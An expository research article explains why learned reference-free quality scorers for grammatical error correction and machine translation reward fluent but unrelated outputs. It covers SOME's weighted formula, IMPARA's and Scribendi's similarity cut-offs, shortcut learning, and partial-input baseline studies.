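# Why learned quality scorers give high scores to correct but unrelated outputs

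## What quality-estimation scorers do and what this failure looks like

Quality estimation (QE) is the automatic rating of a text, such as a translation or a corrected sentence, without comparing it to a human-written reference. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, built a grammar-correction system that answered every faulty sentence with "The weather is mild." The system averaged 1.013 on the QE scorer SOME, compared with 0.846 for the best of ten leading correction systems.

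The answer is in flawless English but corrects nothing. That matters because developers act on these scores. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the uses: comparing translation systems, catching badly broken translations, guiding a system while it generates text, and supplying the reward in language model training. In each case, the score is meant to spare a person from checking every output, so a high score for an unrelated sentence can easily go unnoticed.

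### The two tasks

Most of the evidence comes from machine translation and grammatical error correction. A translation system receives a sentence in one language and returns it in another. A correction system receives a sentence with errors, typically written by a language learner, and returns it with the errors fixed. In both tasks, the input is called the source, the text the system returns is the output, and a correct answer written by a person, if one exists, is a reference.

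A known weakness of scorers that compare the output with a reference is that people can translate or correct a sentence in many good ways, and the reference records only one. *SOME* (Yoshimura, Kaneko and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A learner wrote "There are a lot of disadvantages that people may not realize of", and the reference dropped the last word. One output also changed "disadvantages" to "problems". Another kept "disadvantages" but put a stray "the" in front of it. Human judges preferred the version with "problems". GLEU, an older scorer that measures overlap with the reference, scored the version with the stray "the" higher, 0.630 to 0.586. The SOME scorer, which uses no reference, scored the version with "problems" higher, 0.913 to 0.826.

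References are also expensive, and Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) note in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that they are missing in many settings where people deploy translation systems. The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) traces the first reference-free scorer for grammar correction to a 2016 paper by Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, who took the idea from quality estimation for translation.

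### What each scorer reads

Guerreiro and colleagues group trained translation scorers by what they take as input along with the translation. Some use only the reference, some use both the source and the reference, and quality-estimation (QE) scorers use only the source.

Seven scorers recur in the evidence. Two of them, SOME and IMPARA, score grammar corrections. Maeda, Kaneko and Okazaki (2022) designed IMPARA to need no human ratings. The other five score translations. Rei, Stewart and colleagues built COMET at the translation company Unbabel (*COMET*, 2020), then made a QE version by deleting the reference from the input and shrinking the network to fit (*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, 2020). Guerreiro and colleagues later built xCOMET. Google develops the MetricX series. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the version most relevant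 here, and *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) continues the series. BLEURT, from 2020, is the standard example of a trained scorer that does not use the source text.

| Scorer | Task | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| SOME | grammar correction | output alone for grammaticality and for fluency; source and output for meaning |
| IMPARA | grammar correction | output alone for quality; source and output for a similarity check |
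| COMET | translation | source, output and reference |
| COMET-QE | translation | source and output |
| xCOMET | translation | output with the source, with the reference, or with both |
| MetricX-24 | translation | output with the source, with the reference, or with both |
| BLEURT | translation | output and reference |

SOME and IMPARA count as QE scorers because they take the source as input. But their models that judge how good the sentence is don't receive the source. A separate part compares the output with the source, and the scoring formula determines how much that comparison counts.

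### How a scorer learns

The usual starting point is a language model that has already learned from text in many languages. In COMET this model turns the source, the output and the reference into vectors, lists of numbers that represent each sentence. A small network on top takes the vectors of output and reference, plus the products and differences between the output and each of the other two texts, and returns one number. Training then runs through many outputs that people have rated and adjusts the model's weights to shrink the squared gap between its number and theirs. For a QE scorer $f$, with source $s$, output $h$ and human rating $y$, the quantity to minimise over $N$ rated examples is

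$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(s_i,h_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

Here, $f$ can use the source $s$ but does not have to. If a model can predict $y$ well from $h$ alone, the error is small, and using $s$ can reduce it only a little further.

Rating methods vary. In direct assessment, raters give each translation a single number from 0 to 100. In the more expensive Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme, professional translators mark each error and its severity, and a formula converts the marks into a score. In xCOMET's version, the penalty is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. Yoshimura and colleagues hired five native English speakers to rate 4,221 outputs of five correction systems separately for grammaticality, fluency and meaning, then trained one model on each set of ratings.

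A scorer can also learn from comparisons. A ranking version of COMET receives two outputs for the same source, where raters scored one higher than the other, and training moves the vectors until the better output $h^+$ lies closer to the source than the worse output $h^-$ by at least a margin $\epsilon$. The penalty is

$$\max\{0,\; d(s,h^+)-d(s,h^-)+\epsilon\},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors, plus the same expression with the reference in place of the source.

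Maeda and colleagues generate their ranked pairs automatically from a faulty sentence and its full correction. For instance, "We looked in every hotel in Town trying to give you the best offerd" needs three edits: "in" to "at", "Town" to "town", and "offerd" to "offer". They weight each edit by how far the vector of the corrected sentence moves when they leave that edit out, which gives 0.0045, 0.0178 and 0.0080. Then they apply two different subsets of the edits. The version that fixes "Town" and "offerd" totals 0.0257 and the version that fixes "in" and "Town" totals 0.0223, so the first is ranked as the better sentence. IMPARA's quality model learns to give the better sentence a higher score. Unlike COMET's ranking penalty, this comparison has no term for the source, so the model can learn from it only which of two sentences has the less serious mistakes left.

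### Fluency and adequacy

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) defines fluency as the grammatical correctness and naturalness of a translation, and adequacy as how well it conveys the meaning of the source. A single quality score has to cover both. For example, *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) defines translation quality as both keeping the source meaning and reading fluently.

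The German sentence "Der Zug fährt um acht Uhr ab" means "The train leaves at eight." "The train leaves at nine" is fluent English but a wrong translation. A reader who knows no German can judge the English but can't spot the wrong hour.

No scorer that reads only the output can measure adequacy, however good it is. "The train leaves at nine" is a correct translation of one German sentence and an incorrect translation of another. A scorer that reads only the output $h$ computes some function $f(h)$, so it gives the same score in both cases even though adequacy differs. Fluency doesn't depend on the source, so a function of the output alone can measure it. Shayegh and colleagues rely on this in FluencyX, a fluency scorer that receives neither source nor reference.

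Human raters can score an output high for fluency and low for meaning, or the reverse. In the data of Yoshimura and colleagues, a correction system changed "inversely" to "definitely" in the learner sentence "This will inversely improve the sale of the shop". Raters gave the result 3.8 out of 4 for fluency and 1.6 for meaning. They gave another output, a clumsy sentence about longevity and "living pressure", 2.4 for fluency and 3.8 for meaning.

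A scorer that is given the source can judge adequacy, but it won't necessarily do so. Gain and colleagues distinguish access to the source from grounding in it, since a model may take the source as input and still produce nearly the same score whatever the source is. The evidence from ordinary translations is fairly reassuring. Shayegh and colleagues looked at pairs of translation systems in which professional annotators found one system more adequate and the other more fluent. Such pairs made up 26 to 33 per cent of the total, depending on the test set. The 2022 version of COMET ranked the more adequate system higher in 67 per cent of them, and the QE version of MetricX-24 did so in 66 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for FluencyX. So the trained scorers in wide use measure more than fluency. But these figures are averages over the outputs of real translation systems, all of them attempts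 to translate the source.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". Its toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer predicts the shape in the test pictures, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach have the same problem.

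Some decision rules work only on the training data. Others also work on new data of the same kind, and these include both shortcuts and the rule the designers intended. Only the intended rule still works when the new data differ systematically from the training data. So a test on data of the same kind, however large, cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

A quality scorer can learn to use fluency as a shortcut. The rated outputs come mostly from systems that were attempting the task, and a system that garbles its English will often have garbled the meaning as well. A model that mainly checks whether the sentence reads well would then predict many of the ratings correctly, in training and in any test with outputs from similar systems. It would also give a high score to "The weather is mild", which is fluent but conveys none of the source's meaning.

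Not every high score for an unrelated sentence is a shortcut in this sense, though. SOME's fluency model doesn't receive the source. Yoshimura and colleagues trained it to measure fluency, and "The weather is mild" is fluent, so the problem is how the formula combines the fluency score with the others. COMET-QE does receive the source, but training may not have taught it to use it. The two cases need different evidence and probably different repairs.

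### Unrelated outputs, copies and small errors

Suppose a translation system receives the German train sentence and returns "The weather is mild," the German sentence unchanged, or "The train leaves at nine." A scorer that rates any of these outputs highly has made a mistake. These mistakes have different causes, even though they could all be described as poor robustness.

Juraska and colleagues list "fluent but unrelated translation" among the failures that trained scorers cannot reliably detect. To create examples, they pair a source sentence with the reference translation of a different sentence, of similar length and in the right language. They label the pair 25, the worst score on MetricX's scale, where 0 is perfect. Guerreiro and colleagues call the same fault a "detached hallucination". They create easy examples by replacing the translation with a random sentence, and harder ones by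 replacing it with a wrong sentence whose meaning is close to the source.

A copy of the source has the opposite problem from an unrelated sentence. It keeps all of the meaning but leaves the task undone, because the German is still untranslated or the learner's mistakes are still there. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists COMET-QE among the scorers that fail a test with such copies, meaning that its average score for the copies was no lower than for the human-written texts. COMET, which also compares the output with a reference, is not on that list. A scorer fails on copies when it gives too much weight to the match between source and output and too little to the output itself, and it fails on unrelated sentences for the opposite reason. A check on similarity to the source will therefore catch unrelated sentences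 but miss copies.

An output with a small error is still mostly right. Juraska and colleagues label a reference translation that lacks only its final punctuation mark with a 1, and an unrelated sentence with a 25. A wrong hour in a train timetable is more serious than a missing full stop, but detecting it still takes a close comparison of details, whereas a rough sense of the topic is enough to rule out a sentence about the weather. A scorer that misses "nine" in place of "eight" may still handle unrelated sentences well, so results on small errors are weak evidence of how it handles them.

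## What the scoring formulas and training data allow

For some scorers, the high score for "The weather is mild." follows from the published formula. SOME, IMPARA and the Scribendi Score all combine a judgement of the output alone with a comparison between output and source. The Scribendi Score is an untrained scorer for grammar correction that Islam and Magnani (2021), in *Is this the end of the gold standard?*, built from off-the-shelf tools. The three scorers differ in how a bad comparison result affects the total.

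### SOME adds its parts together

SOME is a weighted sum. For a source $s$ and an output $h$, the default version is

$$\text{SOME}(s,h)=0.55\,G(h)+0.43\,F(h)+0.02\,M(s,h),$$

where $G$ is predicted grammaticality, $F$ predicted fluency and $M$ predicted preservation of meaning. Raters scored each of these from 1 to 4, and SOME rescales the predictions so that a rating of 4 comes out as 1. A model can predict slightly more than 4, which is why, as Goto and colleagues explain, some scores exceed 1.

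They chose "The weather is mild." from more than a million candidate sentences for its grammaticality and fluency scores, and they give its three parts for one source, "You will be interesting in this job?" Grammaticality is 1.031, fluency 1.012 and meaning 0.431. The total is

$$0.55\times1.031+0.43\times1.012+0.02\times0.431=0.567+0.435+0.009=1.011.$$

The average over all sources, 1.013, differs slightly because the meaning score changes with the source, while the other two parts stay fixed. The best ordinary system, T5-11B, averaged 0.846.

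Grammaticality and fluency alone give the weather sentence a score of 1.002. If the meaning model had given it 0, the bottom of the scale, it would still have scored more than 0.15 above T5-11B. As long as $M$ stays between 0 and 1, $M$ can change the total by at most 0.02.

The meaning model also scored the sentence too high. Its score of 0.431 is about 2.3 on the raters' original scale, where 2 means moderate differences in meaning and 1 means a substantially different meaning. A person would surely give a 1 to a remark about the weather in place of a question about a job.

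### Where the 0.02 came from

Yoshimura and colleagues found the weights by grid search. They varied each weight in steps of 0.01, with a minimum of 0.01, which allows 4,851 combinations, and kept the combination whose scores agreed best with human rankings. The rankings came from a 2015 dataset by Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Gillian, in which people ranked the outputs of several correction systems for the same sentence. Yoshimura and colleagues used a tenth of the data to choose the weights and the rest to test them. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the scorer puts every pair of outputs in the same order as the raters, −1 if it reverses every pair, and about 0 if its order is unrelated to theirs. The chosen weights are also the defaults in the code that Yoshimura and colleagues released.

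On these rankings, the meaning score by itself is close to useless, with a tau of 0.022, against 0.502 for grammaticality and 0.494 for fluency. Yet the meaning model predicts human ratings of meaning reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.639, compared with 0.700 for the grammaticality model on its own ratings. Most of the outputs that Yoshimura and colleagues collected had a meaning rating of 3 or higher out of 4. They argue that a correction shares most of its words with the source, so the meaning usually survives whether the correction is good or bad. If nearly every output keeps the meaning, a meaning score can't help much in ranking them.

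Yoshimura and colleagues also tuned a version for ranking whole systems, using a different dataset. The grid search gave fluency a weight of 0.98 and grammaticality and meaning 0.01 each, the smallest weight the grid allowed.

The value of 0.02 was sensible given the tuning data, but it is also why a system can ignore its input and still outscore other systems.

How large would the meaning weight have to be for the ordinary system to come out ahead? An answer needs an assumption about T5-11B's meaning score, so what follows is an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose that score is 1, and keep grammaticality and fluency in their 55 to 43 proportion. The weighted average of those two parts is then 1.023 for the weather sentence and $(0.846-0.02)/0.98=0.843$ for T5-11B. With a meaning weight of $\gamma$, the two systems tie when

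$$(1-\gamma)\,1.023+\gamma\,0.431=(1-\gamma)\,0.843+\gamma,$$

which gives $\gamma\approx0.24$, twelve times the actual weight. The result depends on the assumption, but not wildly. If T5-11B's meaning score were 0.9, the tie would come at 0.27. A better meaning model that gave the weather sentence 0 would lower it to 0.15.

Yoshimura and colleagues list six sets of tuned weights for two versions of SOME and an earlier scorer by Asano, Mizumoto and Inui that has the same three parts. The largest meaning weight is 0.16. Tuning on ordinary corrections never produced a meaning weight as high as 0.24, and there is little reason to expect that more data of the same kind would.

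The grammaticality and fluency models, which are the two large parts of SOME, also make mistakes of their own. For the source "He is going school.", Islam and Magnani scored the output "He He He He He He.", and SOME gave it 0.87. Meaning can account for at most about 0.02 of that, so the other two models must have rated six repetitions of one word as nearly good English. Unlike the weather sentence, this output is not fluent, so the models failed to measure what they were trained to measure, on a kind of text that is probably rare among the corrections they learned from.

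### IMPARA and Scribendi use a cut-off

IMPARA doesn't add similarity to quality. It uses similarity to decide whether the quality score counts at all:

$$\text{IMPARA}(s,h)=\begin{cases}Q(h) & \text{if } \text{sim}(s,h)>0.9\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$Q(h)$ is a quality score between 0 and 1 from a model that receives only the output. BERT, a general-purpose language model used without further training, produces one vector for the source and one for the output. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between these vectors.

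The training of the quality model explains why IMPARA needs the cut-off. Each training pair consists of two partial corrections of one faulty sentence, a better one $h^+$ and a worse one $h^-$. Maeda and colleagues train a raw score $R$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(h^-,h^+)\in T}\sigma\bigl(R(h^-)-R(h^+)\bigr),$$

where $T$ is the set of pairs and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The final quality score is $Q(h)=\sigma(R(h))$.

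This loss depends only on the difference in $R$ between two versions of the same sentence. Both versions share a topic, as in the hotel example, so adding 5 to $R$ for every sentence about the weather and subtracting 5 for every sentence about hotels would leave every difference unchanged, and so the loss too. The training objective therefore doesn't determine how a clean sentence about the weather should compare with a half-corrected sentence about hotels. That depends on what the model learned from its other pairs and from its original language training, and a model that has learned to penalise errors will probably give a high score to any sentence without errors.

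Maeda and colleagues set out to compare corrections of the same sentence, and the training pairs suit that purpose. They didn't overlook outputs that stray from the source, since they added the cut-off to keep those from scoring highly. *IMPARA-GED* (Sakai, Goto and Watanabe, 2025) describes the cut-off's purpose as removing irrelevant sentences that have high quality scores, but drops it from its own version of the scorer.

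Maeda and colleagues justify 0.9 by reporting that it is higher than the similarity between any two corrected sentences in CoNLL-2014, a standard test set. That set has 1,312 source sentences, so this is a fair check against accidental matches. It doesn't guarantee much for a larger collection, where the most similar pair may well be more alike.

The cut-off is also crude for sentences that resemble the source. An output with similarity 0.91 keeps its whole quality score, just like one with similarity 1. Sakai and colleagues found that BERT gives "I like cats." and "I dislike cats." a similarity of 0.980. A "correction" that reverses the meaning therefore passes easily.

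Scribendi works on similar lines with simpler parts. It measures perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable, and compares the spelling of source and output. An unchanged sentence gets 0. A changed one gets 1 if its perplexity is lower than the source's and the texts are at least 80 per cent alike, and −1 otherwise. Two measures of likeness are available and the higher one counts. One compares the words after sorting them, so that a reordered sentence still matches. The other is

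$$1-\frac{D(s,h)}{|s|+|h|},$$

where $|s|$ and $|h|$ are lengths in characters and $D$ is the cost of turning one text into the other, at 1 for each inserted or deleted character and 2 for each replacement. Getting from "I like cats." to "I dislike cats." takes three insertions, and the lengths are 12 and 15, so the likeness is $1-3/27=0.89$. Islam and Magnani take a likeness of 0.8 or more as a sign that the overall meaning has not changed, and this pair is an obvious exception.

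Both cut-offs handle the weather sentence without trouble, though, as the scores from Goto and colleagues confirm:

| Scorer | Effect of a poor match with the source | "The weather is mild." for every source | Best of ten ordinary systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOME (average) | lowers the score by about 0.02 at most | 1.013 | 0.846 |
| IMPARA (average) | sets the score to 0 | 0.000 | 0.763 |
| Scribendi (total over 4,384 sentences) | sets the score to −1 | −4,384 | 2,200 |

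The same sentence gets the best score in the comparison from SOME and the worst possible score from the other two. When a formula adds up separate scores, excellent English can make up for a missing connection to the source. A cut-off on similarity prevents this, provided that the unrelated sentence scores below it.

### When the scorer does receive the source

COMET-QE and the QE version of MetricX-24 each use a single network that takes the source and output and returns a score. They have no separate parts or hand-set weights, so we can't work out from a formula how they will score a correct but unrelated output, though their training data give some idea.

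Every output in a typical training set is an attempt to translate its source. If most of these attempts are competent, their adequacy varies little, and a scorer that ignores adequacy loses little accuracy on the training data.

A toy case puts numbers on this. Let a human rating be the sum of a fluency part $\varphi$ and an adequacy part $\alpha$, and let the two vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. Now take a scorer that measures fluency perfectly and never uses the source. Its correlation with the ratings is

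$$\frac{\sigma_\varphi}{\sqrt{\sigma_\varphi^2+\sigma_\alpha^2}}=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.25+0.01}}\approx0.98.$$

The ratings have a variance of 0.26, and the source-blind scorer explains all but 0.01 of it. Learning to use the source could therefore reduce the average squared error by at most 0.01.

Human ratings also contain noise, which makes the benefit harder to detect. If random disagreement between raters has a standard deviation of 0.2, a perfect scorer correlates with the ratings at 0.93 and the source-blind one at 0.91. With a modest test set, a developer might not be able to tell them apart.

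An unrelated sentence would distinguish the source-blind scorer from one that uses the source. Suppose the sentence's adequacy is 2 points below average, which is twenty times the standard deviation in the training data. The source-blind scorer would overrate it by 2 points, a squared error of 4. If such sentences made up one per cent of the training data, the scorer's average squared error would rise from 0.01 to about 0.05, so training would penalise ignoring the source much more heavily. Some developers add artificial examples of unrelated sentences for this reason. Without them, the training loss doesn't include these large errors.

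### How well the toy case fits real data

This explanation fits grammar correction fairly well. The meaning ratings in Yoshimura and colleagues' data bunch near the top of the scale, and the grid search gave the meaning score little weight. SOME's meaning model may be a small example of the problem in a model that does receive the source. It was trained mostly on corrections that preserved the meaning, and it scored the weather sentence well above the bottom of the scale.

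In recent translation data, systems differ more in adequacy than in fluency. Shayegh and colleagues split the error points that professional annotators gave translation systems in 2023 and 2024 into adequacy errors and fluency errors. Averaged over five test sets, the variance between systems was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency, and adequacy varied more in all five. If the two parts were independent, a perfect fluency scorer would correlate with the total at only 0.5 on these figures. A scorer could not do well on such data by checking only how well the translation reads.

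There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation. These are variances between the averages of whole systems, while scorers mostly learn from single sentences, where the balance may be different. The balance also depends on who took part. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, express it as the share of adequacy in the two variances,

$$\beta=\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\varphi^2}.$$

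The toy case has a $\beta$ of 0.04. The five test sets have values between 0.69 and 0.88, calculated from the variances that Shayegh and colleagues report. Shayegh and Kazemi stress that the systems in any test set are a small, filtered sample, and that the balance shifts considerably between years and language pairs. A set of equally accurate systems, some of which produce clumsy text, would have a low $\beta$.

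Training on comparisons doesn't avoid the issue. Shayegh and Kazemi prove that, for any list of scores, the average squared gap between pairs is proportional to the variance. So if adequacy varies little among the outputs, pairs of them typically differ little in adequacy, and a scorer that learns from rankings gets just as little information about it.

### Fluency as a stand-in for adequacy

$\beta$ leaves out the correlation between the two parts, and for the shortcut that correlation may matter more than the variances. With a correlation of $\rho$ between adequacy and fluency, the source-blind scorer's correlation with the ratings becomes

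$$\frac{\sigma_\varphi+\rho\,\sigma_\alpha}{\sqrt{\sigma_\varphi^2+\sigma_\alpha^2+2\rho\,\sigma_\varphi\sigma_\alpha}}.$$

If we assume, purely for illustration, that $\rho$ is 0.5 for the earlier translation variances of 0.12 and 0.36, the result rises from 0.5 to 0.78. A scorer can therefore perform well without the source even where adequacy varies a great deal, because awkward wording is a sign of a wrong translation.

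Some datasets offer little help in separating adequacy from fluency. Shayegh and Kazemi single out the 2024 Japanese–Chinese set because it lacks systems with only adequacy errors or only fluency errors. FluencyX receives only the output, yet its rankings partly follow adequacy. Shayegh and colleagues suggest that it may have learned this from the correlation between adequacy and fluency in its training data, though they also allow that it may just be an imperfect measure of fluency.

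A correlation of 0.78 leaves much more error than the 0.98 of the toy case, and training will tend to make a model use the source to reduce some of it. But the model learns to tell better attempts from worse ones, for example by detecting a dropped clause or a wrong verb. This may or may not carry over to a sentence that was never an attempt. A scorer that has learned to deduct points for each part of the source missing from the output would deduct many for "The weather is mild," while one that has learned to look for a few typical errors might find none.

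The data don't distinguish between these two scorers, so a model could have taken the shortcut and still looked good, but we can't conclude from this that any particular model did. There are decent reasons to think that many did not. COMET's network receives a ready-made comparison of the source and output vectors, so it can easily learn to use the source. The underlying multilingual model may also already represent a sentence and its translation similarly.

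SOME's weights and the weather sentence's first two scores were enough to settle the question for SOME. Testing a network that receives the source requires keeping the output fixed, removing the source or replacing it with another, and measuring how much the score changes.

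## Agreement with human ratings, with and without the source

Developers usually judge a scorer by how closely its scores agree with human ratings. Grammar correction scorers do very well by this standard, including SOME, which gives "The weather is mild." its highest scores.

### System rankings on SEEDA

The best evidence comes from SEEDA, a benchmark that *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) introduced. It uses the CoNLL-2014 test sentences, corrected by people and by 12 neural systems, including large language models. Three annotators scored the corrections on a 5-point scale, which produced 5,347 pairwise comparisons, according to *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024). The ratings are of whole sentences in SEEDA-S and of individual edits in SEEDA-E. The TrueSkill algorithm turns the comparisons into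 one score per system.

Sakai and colleagues used SEEDA to compare existing scorers with IMPARA-GED, their own version of IMPARA. The first two columns of figures give the correlation between each scorer's ranking scores for the 12 systems and the human ranking scores. The last column shows how often each scorer agreed with people about which of two corrections was better.

| Scorer | Uses a reference | Systems, SEEDA-S | Systems, SEEDA-E | Sentence pairs, SEEDA-S |
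|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | yes | 0.763 | 0.881 | 59.4% |
| GLEU | yes | 0.863 | 0.909 | 67.2% |
| Scribendi | no | 0.674 | 0.837 | 66.0% |
| SOME | no | 0.932 | 0.893 | 77.8% |
| IMPARA | no | 0.939 | 0.901 | 75.3% |
| IMPARA-GED | no | 0.971 | 0.919 | 82.9% |

SOME and both versions of IMPARA correlate with human ratings of whole sentences clearly better than GLEU and ERRANT, which rely on references, but the gap mostly disappears for ratings of edits. A developer who wants to rank ordinary correction systems has good reason to use one of these three QE scorers. But with only twelve systems, a correlation of 0.932 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.77 to 0.98 by the usual approximation, so small differences at the top of the table may not mean much.

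The source contributes very little to these results. It has very little weight in SOME's formula, and IMPARA uses it only for the similarity cut-off, which IMPARA-GED lacks.

### Removing IMPARA's filter

To build IMPARA-GED, Sakai and colleagues first trained a language model to detect grammatical errors word by word, then trained it further in the same way as IMPARA's quality model. They dropped the comparison with the source, so the score depends only on the output.

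They justified this with an experiment on the original IMPARA, keeping its quality model fixed and trying ten language models in the similarity filter with the cut-off at 0.9. With BERT-base, IMPARA's usual choice, every correction in the data passed the filter, so all eight benchmark figures were the same as without it. Every correction also passed with two other models. None of the ten improved agreement on sentence pairs, and BERT-large lowered it from 75.3 to 73.1 per cent on SEEDA-S.

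The filter also rejects some good corrections and accepts some bad ones. A learner wrote that a family "will stay mentally healty as it is, without having emtional stress". A good correction fixes the two misspellings and drops "as it is". An uncased version of BERT-large gives this correction a similarity of 0.787, so the filter rejects it and its score falls to 0. If "healty" is left misspelled, the similarity rises to 0.926 and the correction passes. The filter also lets through reversals of meaning, such as "I dislike cats."

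These faults are real, but the filter does stop outputs like the weather sentence, as intended. SEEDA contained no such outputs, so it could reveal only the filter's drawbacks. The identical benchmark figures therefore don't show that the filter is useless.

Sakai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They write that corrections far from the source are rare among the modern systems in SEEDA, that SOME has the same weakness, and that filtering out adversarial corrections should be a separate line of research. Their argument is reasonable for ranking ordinary systems, but it depends partly on which systems they counted. They used SEEDA's Base setting. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that this setting leaves out the human-written references and the GPT-3.5 outputs with larger rewrites. Even those rewrites are attempts to correct the source,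 so including them would not test for unrelated sentences.

IMPARA-GED reaches a correlation of 0.971 with human ratings on SEEDA-S without using the source, so a correlation of 0.93 or 0.95 on the same benchmark isn't evidence that another scorer uses it. In the same comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often when its prompt focused on fluency (81.9 per cent of SEEDA-S pairs and 83.1 per cent of SEEDA-E pairs) than when it focused on meaning (81.0 and 81.3 per cent). We would expect this if nearly every correction keeps the meaning.

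### Simple features that match trained scorers

A few years earlier, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) had found a similar problem in other tasks. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, they examined whether trained scorers for summaries and dialogue did any better than very simple measurements. They give the example of a dialogue test that contains only professionally written replies and ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would do extremely well on this test without measuring whether a reply suits the conversation.

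For summaries, the study examined faithfulness, meaning whether the article supports what the summary says. Its simple feature was density, roughly the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. Across 16 summarisation systems, density correlated with human ratings about as well as the trained scorer DAE did, and better than FactCC, another trained scorer. DAE had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings but 0.76 with density. For FactCC, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.59.

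A correlation with density doesn't prove that DAE relies on it, since both could be tracking faithfulness. Some rough arithmetic helps here. Suppose density also has a correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings, in line with the finding that it did about as well as DAE. The partial correlation between DAE and the ratings, with density held fixed, is then

$$\frac{0.38-0.76\times0.38}{\sqrt{(1-0.76^2)(1-0.38^2)}}\approx0.15.$$

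On that assumption, DAE adds something to density, but not much.

The consequences are clearest when the task is to decide which of two systems is more faithful. Durmus and colleagues examined all pairs of systems, then only pairs in which both systems were faithful and wrote mostly in their own words. Such systems were the state of the art at the time, and all have low density.

| Scorer | All pairs ranked correctly | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
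|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC rebuilt on a newer language model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The rebuilt version with adversarial training | 85.3% | 59.2% |

On the harder pairs, density, FactCC and DAE all did worse than a coin toss.

The last row shows the remedy Durmus and colleagues tried. They added a second predictor to predict a summary's density from the scorer's internal representation, and trained the scorer to make that prediction difficult. The scorer's correlation with density fell to 0.28. Its accuracy on the harder pairs more than doubled compared with the same model without the second predictor, and its accuracy on all pairs also rose. The improvement is large, but 59.2 per cent is still not far above chance.

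For dialogue, the simple features were the length of a reply and its perplexity, neither of which depends on the rest of the conversation. On one of three datasets, TopicalChat, a combination of the two agreed with human ratings significantly better than any trained scorer did. On the other two, the best simple feature did about as well as the best trained scorer. On PersonaChat that scorer was USL-H, which had a correlation of 0.496 with human ratings and 0.506 with reply length.

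These shortcuts would affect the scores of unrelated outputs differently. A scorer that relies on density would give a low score to a summary about the weather when the article is about a bank, because the summary copies almost nothing from the article. It would give a very high score to a summary that copies a whole paragraph. A dialogue scorer that relies on length and perplexity couldn't detect that a reply is off topic. Some shortcuts therefore depend on the source, and a scorer that uses a shortcut doesn't necessarily reward unrelated text.

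### Training without the source

Partial-input tests measure how well a model performs with part of the input missing. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. A researcher removes one part from every example in the training and test sets, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and compares its results with those of a model given the full input.

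The method is best known from natural language inference, where a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Answering should require the premise, but a BERT classifier that Feng and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone was right 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 88.3 per cent with both sentences. People who write these examples tend to use certain words for contradictions, and a model can learn this pattern.

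Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) applied the test to translation scorers in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* Their human labels measured how much a professional had to edit each translation, from 0 for no changes to 1 for a complete rewrite. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT model on eight datasets from 2018 and 2019, separately using the source and translation, the translation alone, and the source alone.

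Given only the translation, the model kept at least 90 per cent of the full model's correlation with human ratings on five of the eight datasets. The source alone also did well. On the 2019 English–German data, the full model had a correlation of 0.423. The translation-only version reached 90.5 per cent of that, and the source-only version reached 94.6 per cent. Since the source-only version never receives the translation, it must have learned which English sentences are difficult to translate.

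Two features of the data make this possible. Most translations in the 2019 sets needed very little editing, so a model could do well without identifying the bad ones. In the English–German test set, 15.8 per cent of translations had a label above 0.3, but the model predicted a value that high for only 2.3 per cent. The English–German texts also came from computer manuals full of sentences like "Click X to go to Y". About 37 per cent of the translations contained a double quotation mark, and nearly three quarters of those needed almost no editing, so the quotation mark alone was a useful predictor.

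The labels may also miss errors in meaning. In an English–Chinese example, a fluent translation has "statue" where it should have "figurehead". An editor needs to change only one word, so the translation would get a good edit-based label, but annotators who rated it directly gave it 24 out of 100. Partly to avoid this problem, Sun and colleagues built a new dataset with direct ratings from Wikipedia articles in six language pairs.

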